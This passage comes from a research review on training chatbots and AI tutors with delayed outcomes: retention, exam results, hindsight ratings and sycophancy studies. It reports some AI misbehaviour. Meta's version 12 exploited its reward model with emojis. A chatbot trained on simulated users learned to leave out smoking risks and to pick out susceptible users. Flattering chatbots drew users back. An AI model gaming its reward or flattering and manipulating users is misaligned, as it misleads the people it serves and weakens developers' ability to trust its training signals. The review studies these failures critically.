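Preference training can also make an accurate world model worse. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) began with a language model that gave accurate probabilities for the results of a push, then trained it further on comparisons from a truthful judge. This training, which used the standard preference formula described in the first section, moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never happen. As a result, the system held back pushes that were safe. A preference between two descriptions contains no information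 about how often either event occurs. Training on the outcomes themselves kept the misplaced probability to at most 1.4 points. The result shows that such damage is possible, not that it is common. But developers usually train chat models on preferences too, so it is a reason to check any chat model before using it to simulate consequences.

It is also unclear how much a simulation adds to what a capable judge already knows. *Augur* (2026) describes a system that simulates how people would react to a product or policy change over time. Several language models judged 50 past decisions with and without the simulation, and their average gain was smaller than the 6 points the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful improvement. GPT-5.2 improved from 46 percent correct to 66 percent, but Claude Opus, which scored 84 percent from the title of the decision alone, dropped 4 points.

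Liang and colleagues expect hindsight simulation to become more useful as world models improve. The *Augur* result suggests that stronger judges may need it less, at least when nobody is trying to mislead them. The test did not include raters who had just heard a confident false claim, so the result may not apply to them.

### Looking further ahead within a conversation

Other training methods account for a reply's later effects within the same conversation. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) wanted chatbots to ask useful questions instead of answering vague requests at once. A question about tone may help someone who asks for an article more than a finished draft would, but a rater who sees only one reply may prefer the draft.

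Wu and colleagues therefore score a reply $m$ by simulating how the conversation might continue:

$$\text{score}(m) = \operatorname*{mean}_{f}\big[R^*(h, m, f)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $f$ is a simulated continuation, and $R^*$ is a score for the whole conversation. The score combines success at the task, a penalty for making the user read and write too much, and an AI judge's assessment of the interaction. A language model plays the user, and each simulation runs for only a few turns. In tests with windows of one, two and three turns, longer windows generally worked better.

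On hard math problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached 16.5 percent accuracy after this training, compared with 12.5 percent when the researchers only instructed it to ask questions. In a study of 201 people writing documents, satisfaction rose by 17.6 percent and the time they spent fell by 10.4 percent. The score for coding tasks included whether the final program passed its tests, which is a direct check on the result. The score for documents included how closely the text resembled an existing article, which is weaker evidence that the text served its purpose.

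Users' messages also contain feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined a large public collection of ChatGPT conversations and found that in 26.5 percent of users' messages, the user tried a request again and included some feedback, such as asking for more detail. Only 1.25 percent of messages expressed satisfaction. Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite the unsatisfactory answer using the feedback, then trained it to prefer the new version. In a small study, people preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's 72.6 percent of the time.

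Follow-up messages are noisy, because some users complain unfairly or ask for something harmful. When Jin and colleagues kept only rewrites that a reward model scored highly, training raised results on tests with real users' requests by 23.4 points, compared with only 2.5 points without the filter. But the reward model scores a reply before anyone has acted on it, so the filter brings back some of the original problem.

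Jin and colleagues also summarised each user's past conversations into a profile of what that person liked. This resembles a repeated relationship in that earlier dealings affect later ones. But the profile records preferences rather than results, so a user who likes confident answers will get more of them, whether or not the last one was right.

Neither method would reliably catch the false 8K claim. The customer has no reason to object until the television arrives, after the conversation has ended. The customer might return to complain, but nothing would connect the complaint to the earlier reply unless the developers had built that link.

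Hindsight ratings can even make advice worse if users give them before the harm appears. In another experiment by Williams and colleagues, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, then acted on the advice and reported back in the same conversation. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave better ratings, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. The researchers acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, but lung disease does tend to come long after the first cigarette.

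Williams and colleagues also tried training over horizons of up to ten steps. Other researchers had suggested manipulation would be worst with long horizons, which is one argument for keeping them short. But the training was too unstable for them to find any significant increase in harmful behavior.

### Ratings after real events

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a chatbot on ratings people gave after real consequences. The closest work measures how opinions change but does not use those opinions for training. In the browser study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, described in the first section, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, about two days apart, and most changes in trust were downward.

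Interviews with the participants suggest several reasons for the changes. Some had tried the advice and were disappointed. One needed YouTube to follow a ChatGPT recipe and ended up with a smaller meal than expected, although that conversation was not among the rated ones. Others had checked an answer against another source, which could also raise a rating. One participant judged ChatGPT's reply more accurate after reading several research papers. Only the changes that came from trying the advice clearly depend on its consequences, because a careful rater could have checked the sources on the first day.

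The extension matched emails to conversations by topic and shared words, so a newsletter about hotels might have triggered the second survey just as a booking confirmation would. It also missed conversations on phones and anything users did offline.

The counts of changed ratings make the evidence look stronger than it is. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, which would be almost impossible by chance if the changes were independent, yet the reported p-value is 0.068. The test gives that value when four people change their ratings and all four lower them, so the 29 lower ratings probably came from about four participants. By the same reasoning, the 15 higher ratings for harmfulness probably came from three.

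Gebreegziabher and colleagues also warn about *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think that a result was more predictable than it was. For example, a user who missed a flight may blame the chatbot even if the itinerary it suggested was sensible. Simulation has an advantage here because it can average over many possible outcomes of the same advice, while a real user experiences only one.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people in Britain for a much larger trial of personal advice, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. After a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, 75 percent of participants later reported following its advice. The researchers asked about well-being straight after the conversation and again two weeks later, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. They found no significant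 long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversation. In a month-long trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a chatbot designed to seek a relationship with users improved their mood during conversations but not their psychological or social health.

These trials don't show that the advice was bad. One conversation may be too little to change anybody's well-being, and useful career advice could take longer than two weeks to help. Researchers were still able to collect delayed feedback from thousands of people, and a company could run the same kind of follow-up when it compares two versions of a chatbot, instead of relying on clicks and return visits.

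Using such results for training is harder, because a trial shows whether advice helped people on average, while training needs a score for each reply. Simulations avoid this difficulty. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) trained AI agents to run simulated businesses, where a decision about stock might take days to show its effects. The researchers could restore the business to a given morning and run it forward four times with the same history and random events, so any difference in profit came from the agents' decisions. Developers can't rerun a real user's month with a different reply, so they would have to compare many users who received different advice about similar problems.

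## AI tutors: help during practice and results in the exam

Tutoring is one of the few uses of AI in which somebody routinely checks the result. A student who practices algebra with a chatbot usually has to sit an exam without it a few weeks later. Students can enjoy the help and get every practice problem right without learning much, and they may not notice until they see their exam results.

### An ordinary chatbot and one that gives hints

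*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Each class had four 90-minute math sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

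The researchers varied only how students practiced. Some classes had just their textbooks and notes. Others also had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group used the same model, but it was given teachers' worked answers and notes on common mistakes, and instructed to give hints but never the full solution. The table shows scores out of 100, calculated from the effects in the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

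| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and lowered exam scores by 17 percent. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127 percent and made no detectable difference to exam scores. The size of the drop in exam scores with the ordinary chatbot is uncertain. The 17 percent equals 5.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from about 1 to 10, and a simpler comparison that the researchers had planned in advance gave a drop of 3.5 points.

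The ordinary chatbot gave the right answer only about half the time. Its logical errors, which made up most of its mistakes, lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on scores for exam problems that matched the ones it got wrong. If students had learned wrong methods from it, they should have done worse on those problems too. Students mostly pasted in the question or asked for the answer, which suggests that they copied the solutions without working through them.

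Right after each exam, before anyone had marked it, Bastani and colleagues asked students how they had done. Students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot did worse than the textbook group but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Those who had practised with the hint-giving chatbot did no better than the textbook group but thought they had, and they rated the practice as more useful. In return for AI help, the ordinary chatbot group was willing to give up about two more minutes of exam time than the textbook group, and the hint-giving chatbot group about four more.

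Immediate measures can rank two products correctly and still mislead developers about whether either one helps. A developer who compared only the two chatbots could have picked the better one from these opinions or from the practice scores. But the hint-giving chatbot also beat the textbook on both measures, and its users did no better on the exam than students who used the textbook.

The exam came at the end of the same session, so its results were hardly delayed. The harm became visible because students had to work without the chatbot. A developer could run a similar test in an afternoon, but it couldn't show how much students will remember.

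### Testing again a week later

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested more than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County, Tennessee, about a week after a practice session. All the students used the same math platform, but only some had its AI tutor, which avoided giving direct answers. Separately, the researchers required some students to get three questions in a row right before moving on.

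During practice, the AI tutor made students more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. The three-in-a-row rule raised the share of students who got three answers in a row right in the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, but the rule alone produced no clear gain a week later. Among students under the rule, those with the AI tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher on the delayed question about the first exercise they had practiced, though this gain was only marginally significant. The two groups did not differ on the matching question about material they hadn't practiced.

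The small gain is still encouraging, because practice itself raised scores by about the same amount. But a developer who relied on practice results would have greatly overestimated the three-in-a-row rule's effect.

### Why trials in ordinary courses disagree

Three trials reported in 2026 measured results over months of normal teaching, and their findings range from a large loss to a substantial gain. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports the most negative result. The trial covered 2,379 students and 30 teachers at a large American public university in the fall of 2025. The researchers randomly chose which teachers would offer a GPT-4o assistant that could draw on their course materials. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had access to the assistant.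 Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, a difference that was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The abstract of the October 2026 version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the 0.37 figure.

Few students used the assistant, however. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of the students with access ever opened it, and that about 40 percent of those had a single session. If the whole loss came from these users, their grades must have fallen on average by

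$$\frac{0.37}{0.15} \approx 2.5 \text{ standard deviations,}$$

enough to move a middling student into the bottom 1 percent. A few chatbot sessions are very unlikely to do that.

The assistant could also have affected students who never opened it, for instance if their teachers expected it to answer questions and offered less help themselves. Students' recorded participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations, which is consistent with such a change, but also with a chance difference in how many online quizzes and discussions the teachers set. With only 30 teachers, chance differences in teaching or marking could greatly affect the results. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutoring harms learning. Most of the teachers also weren't offering tutoring in the usual sense, since only two ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer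 instead of giving it.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a much more closely supervised trial, with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half the classrooms used Gemini, Google's chatbot, in half their math lessons for eight weeks. They prepared the opening prompts, had students work in pairs on a shared device, and then led a class discussion. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76 percent of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2 percent. Classes used it for about 15 hours on average.

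Students in these classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test that an outside firm wrote and administered. That would take a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Students who were already strong in math gained most. Classes with Gemini also got carefully planned lessons, work in pairs and new devices, any of which might have helped without AI. All the teachers had attended the same training, but only those with Gemini classes had to put it into practice.

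Students may make little use of an AI tutor even when they are supervised. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) is a two-year study of students who were behind in math at 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students in randomly chosen grades spent their daily remedial sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo one click away. They practiced for about 30 minutes a week, but the median student messaged Khanmigo in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. Only 14.5 percent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

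Math scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, who founded Khan Academy, instead stresses 0.14, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. That estimate comes from the second year alone and would be too high if students kept benefiting after they left the remedial program. Oreopoulos and Low found that the gain per hour was close to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI, so Khanmigo may have contributed little. But the program cost only about $15 per student a year, so even a small gain could be worthwhile.

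The comparison groups may explain part of the difference between the Tennessee and Sierra Leone results. In 14 of the 18 Tennessee schools, students in the comparison grades also used math software. The comparison classes in Sierra Leone had ordinary lessons, and the country has few qualified teachers, so the same tutor could easily look better there.

The choice of test also matters, because course grades include homework and depend on who marks them. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) used assessments that students couldn't complete with AI, mostly supervised exams on paper. Teachers designed their own AI tools, and scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.06 to 0.59). This suggests that Liu and colleagues' result doesn't apply to university teaching in general. Overall, the trials favor tutors that teachers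 build into their lessons, but no trial varied design, supervision and hours of use separately, so they can't show which of these matters most.

### Satisfaction, usage and exam results

None of these trials appears to have reported whether students who rated their tutor more highly later got better exam results. The Turkish experiment comes closest. Its students had a more favorable opinion of the AI than their results justified.

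Usage was not a much more reliable sign of learning. Bastani and colleagues found that students with the hint-giving chatbot spent 13 percent more time on it than students with the ordinary one, yet did no better in the exam than students with textbooks. In Tennessee, both practice time and the estimated gain were higher in the second year, but the difference in gains could be due to chance. Students averaged 4.8 hours of practice in each of the last two terms, and the estimated gain was 0.02 standard deviations in one and 0.07 in the other, though that difference could also be due to chance.

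Google reports that each extra hour with Gemini raised scores by 0.016 standard deviations. Sixteen hours at that rate come to 0.26, about the whole effect of the program, so the figure seems mainly to spread the overall gain across the hours. It is not separate evidence that heavier users learned more. Google also wrote that high usage carried "just as much promise" as the better scores. Students have to use a tutor to learn from it, but the Turkish students used their chatbots readily and didn't benefit.

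### What it would take to train on exam results

As of late 2026, no developer appears to have reported using students' later exam results to train a tutor's replies. In the nearest case, *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning chose the practice problems for students on a programming course. These students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the certification exam than a comparison group. The course lasted five months, according to The Hechinger Report, and the exam came at the end, too late to guide the choice of problems for the students who took it. The study used the exam scores to evaluate the method, not as the reward in training.

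A developer could most easily use exam results to choose between two versions of a tutor. *StudentBench* (2026) already makes a similar comparison. It randomly assigns students to different AI tutors and compares their gains on questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. It counts AI and human tutoring as equivalent if their results differ by less than a quarter of a standard deviation, but successive versions of one tutor may differ by much less.

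Suppose a developer assigns half the students to each version and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of $D$ standard deviations at the usual 5 percent significance level. The total number of students needed is about

$$n = \frac{31.4}{D^2}$$

Detecting a difference of 0.25 takes about 500 students, 0.1 takes 3,100 and 0.05 takes 12,500. Adjusting for earlier test scores might halve these numbers. Assigning whole classes instead of individuals can make them several times larger, because classmates share a teacher and tend to do well or badly together. The Sierra Leone trial was only about as precise as one with 300 individually assigned students.

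Even 12,500 students is a small number for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Time is a greater obstacle, because eight weeks of lessons with a test before and after take about ten weeks, which allows perhaps four rounds in a school year. In Sierra Leone, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro after six weeks, so no one could tell from the final test how much each model had contributed.

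Credit assignment is harder still, because training needs a score for each reply. Suppose a tutor sends each student $K$ replies and picks one of two styles at random each time. If using one style throughout would raise exam scores by $D$, each reply in that style adds only $D/K$. Every student also gets close to half of each style, so there is little difference between students to learn from. The number of students needed becomes

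$$n = \frac{31.4\,K}{D^2}$$

With 200 replies and a difference of 0.1, a developer would need about 630,000 students, compared with 3,100 when each student gets one style throughout. This assumes that every reply matters equally. A developer who could identify the few important replies, such as the first one after a mistake, would need far fewer students.

Google says it wants future trials to link particular tutoring moves to learning. It couldn't make that link in Sierra Leone, because students shared devices and it had no way to match a conversation to one student's test. Schools and families would also have to agree to let a company connect children's conversations with their marks.

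A more practical method would be to train the tutor on students' scores in short quizzes taken without AI, and use later exams to check that the quizzes still predict learning. Quiz scores arrive within minutes and reflect only a few replies, which largely avoids delay and credit assignment problems. The developer would have to keep checking throughout training, since a tutor rewarded for quiz scores could learn to drill students on likely questions. Exams can have the same weakness. The Air Force calculus teachers' effect on the current exam, for example, did little to predict how their students would do in later courses. A developer could reduce this weakness by having someone else write the exam and by including material that the tutor hadn't covered.

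## Feeds and companion chatbots trained to bring users back

An online company rarely finds out whether a recipe worked or a piece of advice helped, but it can measure *retention*, the share of users who return to a product after a set time. Retention data costs almost nothing to collect and covers every user, so it is the easiest delayed signal for companies to use. Websites were using long-term user behavior to correct their short-term measures well before chatbots became popular.

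### Advertisements that people learn to ignore

If a search engine shows more advertisements, clicks and revenue usually rise immediately. But people who keep clicking on poor advertisements may gradually stop looking at advertisements in general, which Google's researchers call *ads blindness*. Good advertisements can make people more likely to look at later ones.

In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain how they measured these habits at Google. They showed two groups of users different advertising for months, then showed both groups the same advertising. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the groups had learned. A long A/B test alone was not enough, because the immediate effect of a change also varies with the season and with other updates, which can hide a slow change in behavior. To get results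 sooner, they also compared users who had seen the new advertising all along with users who were seeing it for just one day.

Across ten changes to the advertising, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. An invented example shows how this can mislead a company that runs short tests. Suppose extra advertisements raise revenue by 5 percent at once but eventually make people 8 percent less willing to click, and that this habit develops with a time constant of 60 days. Revenue after $t$ days, compared with revenue before the change, is then

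$$R(t) = 1.05 \times \left[1 - 0.08\left(1 - e^{-t/60}\right)\right]$$

After a week, revenue is still 4 percent higher. The gain disappears after about 54 days, and in the long run revenue is 3.4 percent lower than if the company had changed nothing.

In 2011 Google began giving more weight to users' satisfaction after a click when ranking ads. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. The delayed signal worked well because people who click on a poor ad notice within seconds, and their reaction eventually costs Google money.

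### Early signs of a later return

Each of Google's long-term studies typically took about three months, too slow for routine decisions. The team therefore built a model to predict the long-term effect from measures available much earlier. According to their conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the long-term effect depended on the relevance of the advertisements and the quality of the pages they led to. A *surrogate measure* is an early indicator that researchers choose because it predicts a later result.

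Suppose that 40 percent of new users who save a picture on their first day with an app still use it a month later, compared with 20 percent of those who don't. If 30 percent of new users save a picture, one-month retention is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 20 = 26 percent. When a redesign raises the share who save a picture to 40 percent, the developers can predict after a day, instead of waiting a month, that retention will be 28 percent. The prediction assumes that the extra savers will return as often as the other savers. If the redesign merely put the save button where people press it by accident, the extra savers will still return at a rate of 20 percent, and retention will stay at 26 percent.

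Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, looked for surrogates at Pinterest, where people browse and save pictures. They studied people who had used the site at most one day a week, and asked what they did just before becoming regular users, with at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. About 4 percent became regular users.

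At first, people who clicked on more pictures seemed more likely to become regular users. Once the researchers allowed for how many pictures people saw and how they usually behaved, clicks and brief looks at many topics predicted a lower chance of regular use. Saving pictures and exploring related ones still predicted a higher chance. Even with all the signals together, the model's predictions were only modestly accurate. Given one person who became a regular user and one who didn't, it ranked them correctly 65 to 70 percent of the time.

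Pinterest then trained its home feed to favor pictures that led to further activity, such as downloads. In an online experiment, this raised the number of weekly users by 0.1 percent. The team also tried to avoid pictures that people opened and closed within a second without doing anything further. Overall results for the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed retention falling among less active users. For them, a look of just over half a second often signaled real interest. When the team lowered the limit to half a second for this group, the retention trend became positive for everyone. A surrogate that works for one group can therefore fail for another, and Pinterest discovered this only because it kept measuring retention.

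### From longer chats to more frequent visits

Chai Research used a similar approach for chatbots. Its app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained reward models on what users did after each reply, so they needed no paid raters. The chatbot drafted four replies and sent the one with the highest score.

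One reward model predicted whether the user would keep chatting. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button for a different one, and a third predicted whether both would happen. The researchers gave each version of the chatbot to a separate group of new users for 30 days. The table shows the results relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
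|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most increased retention the least. People may keep typing because a reply confused or annoyed them, which makes the chat longer but gives them no reason to come back. Star ratings were even less useful. Users gave the top score to 84 percent of the replies they rated, and a reward model that predicted top scores made no clear difference to conversation length.

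*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger project at Meta, whose users can create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 versions of its model, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1, and eight of them came after the public launch in July 2024. It trained each version with RLHF, using a reward model based mainly on annotators' judgements of which replies were more engaging. In week-long A/B tests, about a tenth of users typically received the new version and another tenth the current one.

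Meta measured engagement by *breadth*, the average share of periods in which a user was active, and *depth*, the amount of activity among people who used the characters at all. Seven of the eight versions improved both, by up to 8.8 percent for breadth and 19.4 percent for depth. Letting characters create images on request raised breadth by 1.7 percent, so better conversation was not the only cause of the gains.

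Version 12 was the exception. On users' conversations, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, an unusually high figure, but on internal test conversations only 43.7 percent of the time. When real users tried version 12 for a week, depth fell by 2.9 percent and breadth hardly changed. The chatbot had also started using far more emojis. It had learned to exploit the reward model, as Goodhart's law predicts. Nie and colleagues now treat a preference rate above 65 percent as a warning.

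The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 did little better than chance at predicting annotators' choices in live chats over the next three months. Adding new comparisons restored its accuracy, so a company that relies on such a model has to keep retraining it.

Meta's reinforcement learning stage scored only the next reply in a fixed conversation, so its horizon was no longer than in ordinary RLHF. Meta did not use return visits as a reward in training, but it did use engagement figures to help decide which versions and training methods to keep. This guards against a chatbot that bores people within a week, but a week is too short to reveal slower changes. In the advertising example, a week-long test showed a gain from a change that eventually lost money. Nie and colleagues report engagement, safety and how well characters followed instructions,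 but no measure of whether users were better off.

### Why thumbs and continued chats made poor rewards

Meta's team trained models to predict whether a user would give a reply a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. Both agreed fairly well with the annotators' reward model in a small study, but Nie and colleagues concluded that models of this kind were unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning.

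Part of the problem was when users clicked thumbs-up. They often left a clarifying question unrated and approved the final answer, even though the question may have made that answer possible. A chatbot trained on those clicks would learn to give a long answer immediately instead of asking what the user meant. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when flattery and phrases such as "have a good night" are common, so the prediction model came to associate flattery with approval. Both are failures of credit assignment, because one reply gets all the credit for a whole conversation that pleased the user.

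Another problem was that the balance of positive and negative reactions differed widely between topics, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. Suppose 90 percent of reactions to romantic role-play are positive, but only 60 percent of reactions to images. A model can then predict reactions fairly well by recognising the topic, without learning what makes one image better than another. A chatbot trained on the model's scores would gain little from making a better picture, but might gain by turning the request into flirtation. The prediction models also relied too much on the user's mood in earlier messages, which the latest reply could not have caused.

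Meta used the predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or keep chatting only to help select good replies for the chatbot to imitate. This is safer than using them as rewards in reinforcement learning, which would give the chatbot more opportunity to exploit errors in the predictions. Retention avoids the problem of people clicking on the wrong reply only because it isn't tied to any particular reply.

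### Do people return to flattery?

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's test of its April 2025 update, in which users came back more often to the more flattering ChatGPT. Experiments suggest why. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real past conflict over eight rounds with GPT-4o, which they had instructed to treat the person's behavior as either justified or unjustified.

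People who were told they were justified rated the quality of the replies 9 percent higher and their likelihood of using the chatbot again 13 percent higher. They were also 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise try to resolve the conflict. The results were similar in a separate experiment, in which 804 people read a reply to someone else's dilemma and imagined being that person.

These experiments probably exaggerate the appeal of flattery, because the alternative was a chatbot that took the opposite side. People may have been avoiding criticism as much as seeking praise. Participants also only said that they would return, which does not show that they would have done so. However, they called the flattering chatbot objective or fair about as often as the critical one, so many of them apparently did not recognise the flattery.

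In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that presented several perspectives and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the one that agreed, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Each conversation lasted only three turns, so people had no chance to tire of the agreement or see the results of following the advice.

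### Effects after several weeks

In a longer experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues studied 1,364 people in the United States. Some discussed personal matters with one of the three kinds of chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks, and others had no chatbot. The topics involved actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where agreeing too easily could do harm.

People with the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people with the neutral chatbot. They also felt increasingly understood by it as the weeks passed. By the end, they were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between those two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group.

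People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt no better understood by other people than the neutral group did, and their general mood was no better. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent just as much time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot made ordinary conversation seem less satisfying by comparison. The difference is small, and the researchers had classed this measure as exploratory before they began. They also paid people a bonus for completing all 12 sessions, so the trial measured some effects of returning to a sycophantic chatbot, but not how many people would return by choice.

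In the month-long MIT and OpenAI study mentioned earlier, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) let the amount of use vary more freely. They asked all 981 participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and average daily use ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

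People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the month, and socialised less with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This is only a correlation. Across all participants, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

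The comparison between voices suggests that a more engaging chatbot is not necessarily worse for people. Participants with the expressive voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those using text. Yet among people who used it for the same amount of time, those with the expressive voice were less lonely and less dependent. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the randomly assigned groups, because the voice itself affected how long people talked. Someone who uses text for ten minutes a day may differ from someone who talks to an appealing voice for ten minutes.

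### When returning is a good sign

People also return to things that serve them well. Google's users, for example, became more willing to click on advertisements when the advertisements were good. In Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment, 45 percent of people preferred a chatbot that didn't simply agree with them. Someone who chats with a fictional detective every evening may just enjoy it, as others enjoy a television series. Enjoyment is most of the benefit of entertainment, so retention is a reasonable measure of its success.

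Some people lose trust in a chatbot after its flattery misleads them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT and quotes a user who was convinced that a project would succeed and later felt foolish for trusting the chatbot's praise. But only 1.3 percent of the discussions mentioned a loss of trust. About 9.5 percent expressed serious concern about sycophancy, while 10 percent were positive about it or related behavior, in some cases because users found it therapeutic. People who post about ChatGPT may not be typical users, so these figures are a poor guide to how many users stop using it.

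As with garages, return visits are weak evidence of good service when people can't judge the service they got. If a chatbot keeps agreeing with someone that a friend is to blame for a quarrel, that person may never hear the friend's side, and may return to the chatbot because the quarrel continues.

Good help can reduce the number of visits. Suppose sensible advice settles a dispute between flatmates after two conversations, while comforting advice lets it drag on for ten. A developer who judges chatbots by visits will prefer the comforting one. A companion app would record the repeated contacts as engagement, although a call center would count them as a failure. Anderson and colleagues argue that targets for usage and retention reward continued conversation even when less of it would be better.

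They propose that chatbot companies offer an optional mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being, using measures such as regret and progress towards the user's goals. Users could choose whether the chatbot carries out requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that choice alone will be enough, since most people in their experiment chose a chatbot that agreed with them after trying the alternatives. But those people chose between unlabelled chatbots after a few messages. Someone who deliberately signs up for a coach may be more willing to accept criticism, much as people pay personal trainers to make them do exercises they dislike.

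### What a chatbot's memory changes

In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. Only the users could act on what had happened before, so this was not a full repeated relationship. Chatbots increasingly retain users' preferences, past decisions and moods from one conversation to the next.

Memory could make it easier to hold a chatbot accountable for its past advice. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to confront a manager, and the user reports a week later that the meeting went badly. A chatbot with a record of the first conversation can connect the bad result with its advice, admit the mistake and suggest something different. In the first section's inequality, this raises $q$, the chance that harm is both seen and traced. With the user's permission, the developer could also use the report to improve training, which would solve part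 of the credit assignment problem.

A garage loses money when a regular customer leaves, but bad advice affects a chatbot, even after the mistake is traced, only if the developer turns the complaint into a lower training score or uses it to reject a version of the model. If the developer counts only return visits, a user who comes back to complain counts the same as one who comes back satisfied.

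Memory could also help a chatbot adapt to what each user likes. Suppose 60 percent of users like reassurance and 40 percent like blunt criticism, whatever their problem. A chatbot that treats everyone alike can please at most 60 percent. One that remembers how each person reacted can please them all, and its ratings and retention will probably rise even if its advice is no better. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that could already pick out susceptible users from clues in a conversation, and months of notes would make that easier. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that personalisation may increase sycophancy. They also suggest that a chatbot that remembers everything could make human company seem like hard work, even if it flatters no one.

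A chatbot's long memory also makes it harder to leave. Someone who switches to a competitor has to explain their job, health and family again, so they may stay with a chatbot that gives mediocre advice. Retention therefore becomes a less reliable sign of quality as the relationship becomes more important to the user. Letting users take their records with them would reduce this problem.

None of these trials compared the same chatbot with and without memory, so they can't show whether memory does more to correct bad advice or to make flattery more effective. A company could test this by turning memory on for a random half of its users and asking both groups months later how the decisions they had discussed turned out.

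## Rewarding outcomes in coding agents, and the case for short horizons

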